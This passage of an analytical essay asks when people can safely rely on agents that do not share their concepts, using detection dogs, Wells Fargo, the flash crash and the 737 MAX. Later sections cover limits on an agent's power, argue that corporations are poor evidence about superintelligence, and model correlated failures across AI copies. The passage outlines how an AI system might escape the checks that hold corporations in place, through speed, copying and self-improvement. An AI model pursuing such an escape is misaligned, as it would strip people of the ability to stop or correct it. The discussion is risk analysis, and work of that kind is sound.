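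The evidence has gaps. Nobody measured how much vapour escaped from the bag, there were only seven dogs with a few attempts each, and some of the late improvement may have come from learning that particular bag. It is also puzzling that both dogs from the original incident were among the three that succeeded at the first attempt in the last experiment. One of them may have been lucky, since it had given false alerts through most of the tests.

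Still, the results fit a simple account in which the dogs had learned a category something like "a little of this smell" and the handlers took it to be "explosive". The two had always coincided in practice sessions, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had for the CoinRun agent. Another hundred successful sessions with 30 g would have made everyone more confident without revealing the difference.

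Certification was unlikely to reveal this fault either. The dogs had met every requirement for deployment, and an examiner can test only with what is available and safe to hide. Even the current American certification test would probably not expose it. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) put working teams through that test and hid about 115 g at a time in most searches, so a dog could pass and still miss 13 kg.

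### Teaching a broader category

An obvious remedy is to train the dogs on more versions of a target, because they might find it easier to learn what the versions have in common than to memorise each one. Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021) tested this on ten dogs in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*. Five dogs learned two forms of a chemical used in home-made explosives, and five learned six forms. All ten were then tested on a new mixture of the chemical and another substance. In each trial, a dog chose between a dish containing the mixture and a dish containing only the added substance.

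The dogs that had learned two forms chose correctly 56% of the time and those that had learned six did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. No single dog did better than chance. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the dogs had learned "individual instances" and not the category they belonged to.

This may be too harsh on the dogs. The experimenters gave no reward for the new mixture, to avoid teaching it during the test, and the dogs' accuracy on the familiar smells also fell, from at least 80% to about 63%, so something about the test had put them off. The added substance may also have masked the target or produced a configural smell too unlike anything in training. Six examples may also have been too few. Dorman and colleagues mention dogs that learned, after training on 40 odours, to tell smells with a fire accelerant from smells without one. But dogs in another project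 trained on 50 urine samples from men with prostate cancer and then failed with samples from new patients, apparently because they had memorised the old ones.

Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors*, had more success by instead varying the smells mixed with the target. Their four dogs put their noses into a port where a computer-controlled machine delivered smells. If the target was present, the dog had to keep its nose there for about four seconds, and if not, it had to pull away. Two dogs learned to detect the pure target and reject other smells. The other two learned to find the target in blends of up to five smells that changed from trial to trial, and to reject similar blends without it. After 25 days, all four dogs were given blends, some with ingredients new to them. The pairs then swapped training methods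 and repeated the process with a second target.

The dogs were more accurate while training on the pure target, but they began missing it as soon as it came mixed with other smells, even familiar ones. Their false alarms did not increase, so they were failing to recognise the target rather than being generally confused. After training on blends, the dogs did about as well with new blends as with old ones. Four dogs is a very small sample, and the test was a bigger change for those that had only known the pure target, but the pattern held across some 4,000 trials.

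The two experiments are compatible. Dorman's group varied the target and always presented it alone, so a dog could succeed by memorising two or six whole smells. Hall and Wynne varied the surroundings so much that memorising whole smells could not work, and only the target reliably predicted a reward. Dorman and colleagues suggest that varying the surroundings may be more efficient. This is the same remedy as scattering the coins in CoinRun, and it has the same limitation: the trainer must know in advance what is going to vary. For example, training a dog on hundreds of blends does not expose it to a quantity as large as 13 kg.

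### Working teams under test

Karpinsky and colleagues' trial shows that ordinary training falls far short of covering what dogs may meet. They tested teams from police forces, government bodies and private firms at three American sites. The national standard requires a team to find 90% of the explosives with false alerts below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a day of testing met it. The best found 88%, and 46 found less than 70%. Teams that did well in the standard searches generally did well in more realistic ones too, so the test format alone doesn't explain the low scores.

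Heat, tiredness and nerves may have played a part, but the results varied a lot between explosives, and the researchers think the most likely reason is that many teams seldom get to practise on some of them. Packaging mattered as well. Many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes, and at the first site, where the examiners taped the parcels shut, teams found one of the explosives in only 5% of searches. The next day the figure was 67%. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* reports that less than a day of structured training may produce a similar improvement. However, most of the dogs in that study first needed extra work on one of the explosives, so it is hard to say what helped.

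The false alerts are as informative as the misses. Marker pens and anti-static bags caused the most, and trainers routinely use the pens to label samples and the bags to store them. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) interviewed handlers at two of the sites. One thought a dog had alerted to a container simply because it was unfamiliar, and several believed their dogs had learned that anything odd in a test was likely to earn a reward. Some of these dogs may therefore have learned a category closer to "things trainers have prepared" than to "explosives", two categories that cover nearly the same things in a training hall but not at an airport.

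In *new study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*, a news report from Florida International University, Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, says that handlers are not getting the support they need, and does not blame the standard. This seems fair, since most of the failures had to do with what the dogs had been able to practise on, and some of those failures shrank overnight.

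### The handler's share of the error

A detection dog's search has an official result only when the handler calls an alert. The best-known study of how handlers influence these results is *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, by Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer (2011). They recruited 18 certified drug and explosives teams. According to their university, UC Davis (2011), the searches took place in a church, chosen because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. The experimenters told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three targets, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the rooms. They also hid sausage and tennis balls in two rooms as decoys to attract the dogs. One room had only paper, one had only decoys, one had paper at the decoys, and one had neither.

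The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them wrong, because there were no drugs or explosives anywhere. According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert. In the rooms with paper, alerts clustered at the paper, which attracted more of them than the sausage and tennis balls did. Where alerts occurred depended more on what the handlers believed than on what interested the dogs.

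The study does not show that belief caused all 225 alerts. The average number of alerts was about the same in every room, including the one with no paper and no decoys, although searches with no alert were more common where there was no paper. Handlers had heard that any of the rooms might contain a target, so the study had no baseline room that they believed to be empty.

The study also doesn't show how the handlers' belief had its effect. The dogs may have picked up on a glance or a pause, as did Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to count but was reacting to tiny movements by the people watching. Or the handlers may have called alerts that the dogs never gave. An observer recorded only what the handlers said, and Lit asked for somebody to repeat the study with video.

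That took a long time. Many handlers felt tricked, and Lit later called the study "a real career-ender", according to the radio station WSIU. The blog post *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014) summarises a second experiment, in which dogs indicated the target scents whatever their handlers believed. False alerts seemed to rise with the handlers' belief, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect may be absent, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

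In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional teams and 39 teams that compete in scent work as a sport. Each team searched three areas, and the third contained no target. Half of the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and the rest did not. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of targets made no significant difference.

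This experiment tested something milder than Lit's did, so it is not clearly a failure to replicate Lit's result. Nobody misled the handlers about a particular spot. The informed handlers said afterwards that they had expected a target in the third area about as much as the uninformed handlers had. Many had missed one of the first two targets, so they had reason to think that one remained. Knowledge did affect how the sport teams searched. Uninformed teams spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. Of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew that none were left, two still called an alert.

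The people running a test can influence it too. In a single-blind test, the examiner knows where the target is but the handler doesn't, and *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that the examiner's behaviour can guide both dog and handler. In a double-blind test, nobody present knows, as in a real search. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, analysed six years of drug-detection trials with 133 teams. In single-blind trials, 94% passed the vehicle search and 100% the luggage search, compared with 72% and 88% in double-blind trials. Leaked cues would explain the drop, though unfamiliarity with the test may also have contributed, because many teams that failed passed on a second attempt. DeChant and colleagues found no such difference, but their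 examiner was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues.

Information also gets lost between dog and handler. When teams in DeChant's experiment missed a target, the professional dogs had sniffed at it for 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby, and the sport dogs for 3 seconds longer. The dogs had apparently noticed something, but either they did not give a clear alert or the handler did not recognise it. One handler told Sucher and colleagues how they had learned the job: "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change". If a dog reacts to 90% of targets and its handler reads 80% of those reactions correctly, the team finds only 72% of targets. With the same handler, a dog that reacted to every target would raise that only to 80%.

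Familiarity between handler and dog, which Wood recommends, does improve results. *You Are Not My Handler!* describes nine dogs that worked with two handlers. The dogs found significantly fewer targets with the second, and three would not work for that person at all. But a dog closely attuned to its handler can also easily adopt the handler's mistakes.

In step 1 of the reliance argument, therefore, what is reliable is the dog and handler together. The handler cannot inspect the dog's categories and has to interpret its behaviour, and that interpretation depends on the handler's expectations. A record of success applies to that dog with that handler under those test conditions, and it may not hold if any of them changes.

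### Why people can live with these mistakes

Step 2 is clearly true of detection dogs. Their categories differ from their handlers', and experiments can identify some of the differences. Step 1 is less certain. It holds for the smells, amounts and packaging that a team has practised with, but given Karpinsky's figures, it is surprising that anybody feels safe with teams that miss a third of the explosives in a test.

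One reason they can is that bombs are rare. A handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching some 500 cars, all clean. If one car in 100,000 carried a bomb, a team that checked 500 cars a day would encounter one about every 200 working days. A team that finds 60% of bombs would miss one every 500 days on average, and a team that finds 90% would miss one every 2,000. Real bombs are surely much rarer, so either team could work for years without a disaster, and their records would look the same.

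A second reason is that other people check. The two dogs in the field passed the bag, but somebody still found out what was in it. A false alert usually leads to a search by hand, which is a nuisance and sometimes unfair to the person searched, but seldom a catastrophe.

Sending a second dog was a much weaker check than it must have seemed. Both dogs had practised on the same small samples and both missed the same bag. Most of the agency's dogs also missed the large sample in the later test. Failures with a shared cause like this are correlated, and adding more agents gives little protection against them. This one was limited to the seven dogs of one agency, which changed its training once it knew. After two rewarded attempts, six dogs found the large sample, up from three.

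None of this depends on how a dog represents smells. If a bag the dogs cleared went straight onto an aircraft and nobody looked at it again, relying on them would be reckless, even though their noses and categories would be the same.

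## Corporations, markets and software: how foreign are they?

Dogs satisfy step 2 of the reliance argument, but the other familiar cases are less clear. People staff corporations, trade in markets and write software, so human concepts go into all three. If those concepts also determine what the three do, relying on a company is more like relying on a colleague than on a dog, so it is poor evidence about agents whose concepts differ from ours.

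### Where the concepts come from

A company acts only through the people in it. The clerks who handle a bank's loans know what a debt is, and they would notice if an applicant were six years old even if no rule mentioned age. Employees also have their own ideas of fraud and cruelty, so they can recognise a wrongful order without training. They can then refuse it, tell a newspaper about it or testify in court. Many keep quiet out of fear or self-interest, though they usually understand what is wrong.

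Markets look more foreign, because nobody runs them and nobody knows all the reasons behind a price. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use facts scattered among millions of people. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know what happened, but that single number contains the part of the news that matters to them.

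Manufacturers therefore rely on a process they can't inspect, but its inputs are human. The price of tin depends on what buyers would give up to get it and what sellers want in return, and any of them could explain their reasons. Combining those reasons into a price does distort them, because "demand" in a market means willingness and ability to pay, not need. A hungry person without money adds nothing to the demand for bread, so grain can leave a region where people are starving. People understand the difference between demand and need well, which is why governments and charities step in during a famine.

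Conventional software starts from a specification that people write in their own terms. A payroll program might deduct a pension contribution from anyone aged 22 or over, because somebody decided on that age and a programmer typed it in. The processor has no concept of a pension, but a person chose each condition it checks. A rule can still be bad, like the junk-mail filter's rule about the word "prize". The program then sorts things in a way that no sensible person would, but anyone who can read code can see why.

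### Can an organisation have concepts of its own?

The best case that institutions are foreign comes from *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, over and above their members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out three conditions: an agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A firm can meet all three, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street can't. A market probably can't either, since economists can explain prices without supposing that the market itself believes or wants anything.

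A group's judgement can differ from that of every one of its members. Suppose a company's policy is to launch a product if, and only if, it is safe, legal and profitable. Three directors each have a different doubt:

| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

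If the directors vote on the three conditions and then apply the policy, the company launches a product that all of them think it shouldn't. If they vote directly on the launch, the company holds that the product meets every condition but still refuses to launch it, which contradicts the policy. List cites mathematical results showing that a group cannot always be consistent if it takes its view on each question straight from its members' views on that question. To stay consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that few or none of its members hold.

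This is weaker evidence of foreignness than it may seem. The company in the example reaches a verdict that none of its three directors holds, but it uses the ideas of safety, legality and profit, which they all share. An outsider who read the minutes could follow every step. List's *Group agency and social ontology*, which summarizes the work with Pettit, describes group agency as still having "individualistic" foundations.

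O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, makes a different case, borrowing the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". On this account, we have given companies one overriding objective, profit, and the people inside often fail to restrain them because stock options give executives and directors the same objective. This is mainly a claim about goals, but it also suggests how a company could come to act on a foreign concept. To pursue a goal, a large organisation has to measure something, then pay and promote people according to the measurement. The measure can become the category that determines what the organisation does, even if everyone who works there thinks in other terms.

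### Wells Fargo and the meaning of a sale

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted each customer to use several of its products. Its retail division counted the accounts, cards and other products that branches sold, and set sales targets that rose every year. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm, managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Some managers phoned branches several times a day for the latest figures.

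Employees responded by opening accounts that customers didn't need and often didn't know about. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million and says the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million. A sale ordinarily involves a customer who agrees to buy something, but the bank counted any opened account as one and rewarded it whether or not the customer had asked for it.

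The bank did check quality by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, on the theory that people put money into accounts they want. This "funding rate" fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which was a fair warning. But managers also tied bonuses to the funding rate, and some employees began moving a customer's money from an existing account into a new one, or briefly depositing their own, to make the new account count as funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that may have involved this. In Arizona, the regional head told a manager to aim for the minimum rate of 87.5%, because insisting that customers fund every account would reduce sales.

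Wells Fargo's employees knew what it meant for a customer to agree to something, unlike the dogs that walked past 13 kg of explosive, which had no access to their handlers' concept of an explosive. Many of the employees complained, and regional leaders told their superiors that the targets were producing accounts that customers neither needed nor used. Even Carrie Tolstedt, who went on to run the retail division and defend the targets, had written in 2004 that a bank which paid its staff for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble". Also in 2004, an internal investigator reported that cases of staff gaming the targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680.

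Some people at the bank had the knowledge but could not or would not change the category. The legal, personnel and audit departments each handled cases one at a time, and none pieced together the overall pattern. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the division was dismissing about 1% of its workforce a year for sales violations, and took this as evidence that the other 99% were honest. The figure included only the people the bank had caught, and it recurred every year. The directors learned from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations since 2011.

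Outsiders exposed the practices. The Los Angeles Times published articles about them in 2013, the city attorney sued in 2015, and federal regulators followed. The directors' lawyers then interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the resulting report failed at its three tasks of finding the root causes, preventing a repetition and restoring trust. A board investigating its own bank has a reason to be lenient with itself, though this one listed three things it should have done better. The basic finding about the sales targets is more reliable, because so many employees had independently described the same pressure.

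### The flash crash and the meaning of a busy market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion of market value. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. One asset manager had decided to protect its portfolio by selling 75,000 E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the US futures regulator, values the contracts at more than $4 billion.

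The firm used a program that kept its sales at about 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. This rule is reasonable on most days, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, and a large seller can then sell faster without pushing the price down. The program used the category "busy market" as a proxy for "market with buyers".

That afternoon the two diverged. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold anything for long. These firms began passing the contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators as saying that in 14 seconds the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Every pass added to the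 volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling more.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let *V*ₜ be the volume in minute *t* and *B* the volume from everybody else's ordinary business. If each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* more times within the minute, then

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*ₜ.

With no extra passes, volume settles at about 1.1*B*, so the program hardly affects its own signal. With five, it settles at about 2.2*B*. Once *k* is above about ten, volume doesn't settle, and the program keeps selling faster until it has nothing left. Nobody knows the value of *k* for that afternoon, and real traders did not behave so regularly, but the model shows why a rule that was harmless in a calm market could become dangerous when traders were passing contracts among themselves.

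People dispute how much of the crash this one program caused. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, replied that the sale was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it lasted. The last figure is weak evidence that the program was harmless, since its target was 9% of volume however heavy trading became. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the three days before. Chilton thought there was no single culprit. These accounts are consistent if each firm was following its usual rule and the combination caused the damage.

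The episode also shows a limit to Hayek's account, which assumes that prices reflect people's judgements. For a few minutes, prices depended largely on programs reacting to each other's activity and had little to do with what anyone thought American companies were worth, which makes this the most foreign behaviour in any of the three cases.

Staff from the SEC, America's stock-market regulator, and from the futures regulator searched the data, interviewed traders and reconstructed the day of the flash crash (SEC, 2010). According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, about 250 firms had traded E-Minis during the critical hour. The regulators concentrated on the firms with the largest positions and noticed one that had only sold. That firm's rule could be stated in a sentence, but the regulators took nearly five months to explain how it had interacted with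 everybody else's.

### The 737 MAX and the meaning of a stall

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing intended it to make the MAX feel to pilots exactly like the previous 737. If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a sudden loss of lift (a stall), MCAS pushed the nose down.

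The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. In practice, its category "close to a stall" was therefore "this sensor reads high", and the two matched as long as the sensor worked. In both accidents the sensor gave a false high reading, and the software pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

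If a sensor gives a false high reading on a fraction *q* of flights, software that uses one sensor will activate wrongly on the same fraction, even if it alternates between two sensors from flight to flight, as MCAS did. If the software acts only when both sensors read high, and they fail independently, the fraction falls to *q*². If *q* is one in 100,000, *q*² is one in 10 billion. A shared cause, such as careless maintenance of both sensors, would make the real figure higher, but a second sensor would still be a large improvement. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the MAX could fly again.

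People at Boeing had foreseen the problem. In December 2015, an engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once per activation.

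Meanwhile, the airliner's version had become more powerful. Boeing's first design could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, managers approved raising the limit to 2.5 degrees and letting the system operate at lower speeds too. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The company assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

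The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised that the tail was moving when it shouldn't and told the others how to cut the power to it. They landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but not the remedy, so the next crew had to work it out themselves and didn't do so in time.

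The committee blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and poor oversight by the FAA. Its Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which the committee takes as a sign that the rules were inadequate. The design documents describe the single sensor, so there is little to argue about on that point. Investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers.

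### Reading the rule afterwards

In all three cases, investigators could describe the category in use in plain words: an account opened, 9% of recent volume, one sensor reading high. It was then fairly clear what to change. Wells Fargo abolished its product sales targets, and Boeing had to connect the second sensor. Both changes were edits to a rule, and whoever edits a rule can check that the new one matches what they intended.

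A trained neural network has no line of code that defines a stall. Its categories depend on billions of weights that nobody chose individually, so an investigator can have a copy of every weight and still not know which situations the network treats alike. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a chapter on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, notes that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human beings, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators.

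AI models are only partly opaque. Researchers can measure how a model groups particular things, as Li and colleagues did with care and harm, but they have to choose which concepts to look for and can easily miss a category nobody has thought of. A model's categories are also harder to correct than those in ordinary software. Training on verdicts left the categories almost unchanged in the models Li and colleagues studied, whereas changing "one sensor" to "two sensors" in a flight program directly changes its category.

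An obvious reply is that nobody understands a large organisation or an old program either. At Boeing, for example, Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX project, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. A company may also depend on decades-old code whose programmers retired without leaving notes. People already rely on both, so they might ask why a neural network should have to meet a higher standard.

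The reply is right that no single person understood these systems, but there were people who understood the parts that failed. The engineer who wrote the 2015 email described the weakness of MCAS in one sentence, and branch staff could have explained what was wrong with the sales targets. Investigators had to find the right people and documents and put the pieces together, but they didn't have to discover a new kind of concept. A patient programmer can do something similar with old code, line by line, because the people who wrote it used conditions that meant something to them. When part of a neural network fails, there may never have been anyone who understood that part.

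This difference is most useful after an accident. It did much less to prevent these three, because the people who understood the danger weren't the ones making the decisions, or their managers didn't listen. The flash crash also shows that people can write and understand every rule in a system and still fail to foresee what the rules will do together. Very large, tangled programs are close to neural networks in this respect, since code that would take a team ten years to read is little help in an emergency. So is code that an AI model has written and nobody has read, although someone could read it.

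### Made of people, or by people

These cases therefore give step 2 much less support than dogs do. Corporations give the least because, although their working categories can differ from ours, the people inside them have ordinary human concepts and investigators can question them. Software differs from us more, since a program only follows its rule, but a person wrote that rule and others can read it. Markets made up mostly of human buyers and sellers run on human valuations. Markets made up mostly of fast programs are more foreign, but the flash crash makes them an awkward example of safe reliance. The guide dog still establishes step 3.

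Human involvement is a fifth safeguard, though clearly not a sufficient one. Corporations and markets are made of people, and people choose the rules of conventional software. If Wells Fargo had had the same targets and bonuses but its branch staff had recognised nothing except accounts opened and funded, no employee would have complained to a regional manager or contacted a reporter, and the lawyers would have had nobody in the branches to interview. Customers would still have noticed unexpected cards and fees, so the scheme would probably have come out eventually, but later and after more harm.

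AI has a weaker form of this safeguard. List points out that people constitute a group agent, while they typically only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. A language model probably acquires many human concepts by learning from human writing. It can also refuse a request, but its refusals depend on how it groups requests, so they are not an independent check on its categories. Companies that use AI can partly make up for this by keeping people in the jobs where somebody might notice that a sale isn't really a sale. If they give those jobs to AI systems instead, the companies become more foreign, and their past record becomes a worse guide to how safe it is to rely on them.

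## Limited power

A guide dog's mistake at a crossing can kill somebody, but it can't hurt anyone in the next town. This limit doesn't depend on the dog's concepts, and it holds whether the dog misread the traffic or was chasing a squirrel. Limited power is an attractive safeguard for people who rely on an agent they don't understand, because it works even if nobody knows why the agent went wrong.

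An agent's power, in the sense that matters here, is the largest loss it can cause before somebody stops it. That depends on its reach (how much damage one action can do), its speed, the number of copies at work, and its ability to resist correction, which determines how long it keeps going. If the worst single action does damage *d*, each copy takes *s* actions a minute, *n* copies are running and people need *t* minutes to stop them, then

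largest loss = *d* × *s* × *n* × *t*.

This formula is crude, since an agent may run out of things to damage, but it shows that the four factors multiply, so an agent ten times stronger on each has 10,000 times the power. The formula has no separate term for cleverness, which may increase any of the four.

### Lifting the limits one at a time

The removal test gives a clear result for guide dogs, since no school would hand out a dog without the usual limits on its power, even if its concepts were unchanged. If a dog's refusal to cross turned every traffic light in the city red, its judgement would be as good as ever, but ambulances would be stuck all over town whenever it balked at a harmless van. If it moved as fast as a car, its handler would be in the road before they could let go of the harness. If every guide dog in the country were a copy of one dog, a new kind of silent car might make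 them all fail in the same month. A handler who loses confidence in a dog can normally drop the harness and ring the school, but that wouldn't help if the dog were strong enough to drag them along anyway.

A firm has far more power than a dog, but its power is also limited. The harm at Wells Fargo was largely financial, and a bank can refund money. A water company with an equally careless idea of "clean" could do harm that no refund could undo. The bank's staff also took years to open the unauthorised accounts, which gave outsiders time to find out. If they had opened them all in an afternoon, the harm would have been done before anyone complained. Customers could move to another bank, but that would not have helped if every bank had been a copy of Wells Fargo with the same sales targets. If the bank could have cancelled the city attorney's lawsuit, the scheme might have gone on much longer.

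Boeing loosened two of these limits when it let MCAS move the 737 MAX's tail further and act repeatedly. A stopping mechanism also has to be about as fast as the agent it stops. In the flash crash, programs traded too fast for people to step in. According to the regulators' final report, prices began to recover after the exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program.

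### Are corporations already superintelligent?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. People who doubt that one would be dangerous sometimes argue that large corporations are already superintelligences. A large corporation can do things no individual could, and it pursues profit rather than human welfare, yet corporations have not wiped us out.

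Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations excel at work that people can divide up. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a firm the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than enter the strongest player on its staff, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players chose their moves together. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

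Corporations are also slow to react, even though they get through a huge amount of work in a year. In network engineers' terms, they have high throughput, the amount that gets through in a given time, but also high latency, the delay before any one item arrives. A disk sent by post has both, because it can hold an enormous file but takes days to arrive. A corporation can't react faster than its members can think, and meetings usually make it slower. This is partly why governments, which are also slow, can often keep up with corporations.

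Corporations face governments, trading partners and rivals of their own size, all made up of people who think about as fast as their own staff. The people inside a corporation also have their own interests. Arbital notes that if a firm murdered a rival's chief executive, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. Some companies have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, and Yudkowsky's example is the tobacco industry. But even a tobacco company's employees might balk at a plan that would kill them too.

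An AI system might have none of these limits. According to Yudkowsky, it could think much faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, improve its own algorithms, and get so far ahead that it no longer needed to bargain with anyone. Some of these advantages are speculative, but speed and copying are ordinary properties of software. The history of corporations is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence. It shows only that people can live with strong agents that are slow, internally divided and surrounded by others of similar strength.

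### How much better are a thousand heads?

A simple model shows why hiring more people makes a firm broader more easily than it makes it brilliant. Suppose each person proposes one plan, and the plans' scores follow a bell curve with a mean *μ* of 100 and a standard deviation *σ* of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. The firm collects *n* plans and uses the best one. Its average score is

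E[best of *n*] = *μ* + *σm*ₙ, where *m*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *nφ*(*x*)Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*.

Here *φ* is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a plan scores no more than *x* standard deviations above the mean. The terms inside the integral describe the case where the best score is *x*, with one of the *n* plans scoring *x* and the other *n* − 1 scoring less. On average, the best plan scores *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean.

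| People | Average score of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Going from ten people to a hundred adds 19 points, but going from a thousand to ten thousand adds only 12. Versions of this calculation in online debates give lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. Those figures would fit a standard deviation of 10 or 11 rather than 20, but the gains shrink in the same way. A single agent whose ordinary plans scored 180 would usually do better than ten thousand people choosing their best plan.

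The model overestimates the firm in two ways. First, it assumes that people's plans are independent, although colleagues read the same reports and often have similar training. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two plans, the gain over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the best plan from a thousand people scores 146 on average, which is lower than the average for the best plan from a hundred people working independently.

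The model also assumes that somebody can recognise the best plan. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, the gain halves, and the plan chosen from a thousand people's proposals scores 132 on average, about what a perfect judge would get from ten people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it proved crucial to AlphaGo's win. A committee of strong players would almost certainly have rejected that move if somebody had suggested it.

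However, the model leaves out the division of labour, which is where Boeing gets its strength, so it fits strategy better than aircraft design. A thousand copies of one AI model that each propose a plan face the same diminishing returns as a thousand people, and their plans are probably more alike. The copies therefore add power mainly by doing a thousand things at once. To get much better plans, a developer has to train a better model.

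### When copies fail together

Suppose a thousand guide dogs each make a serious mistake on 1% of days, independently of one another. About ten make a mistake on an average day, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in ten million. Now suppose that a thousand copies of one AI model all mishandle something in the same way on 1% of days, such as a misleading web page or a faulty update. The average is still ten failures a day, but all thousand copies fail on one day in a hundred, on average, and none fail on the other 99. A society that can cope with ten accidents every day may not be able to cope with a thousand at once.

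Much weaker correlations also matter. If each agent fails with probability *p*, and *ρ* is now the correlation between any two agents' failures, the number of failures has a variance of

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For the independent dogs, this gives a standard deviation of about 3. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32 without changing the average.

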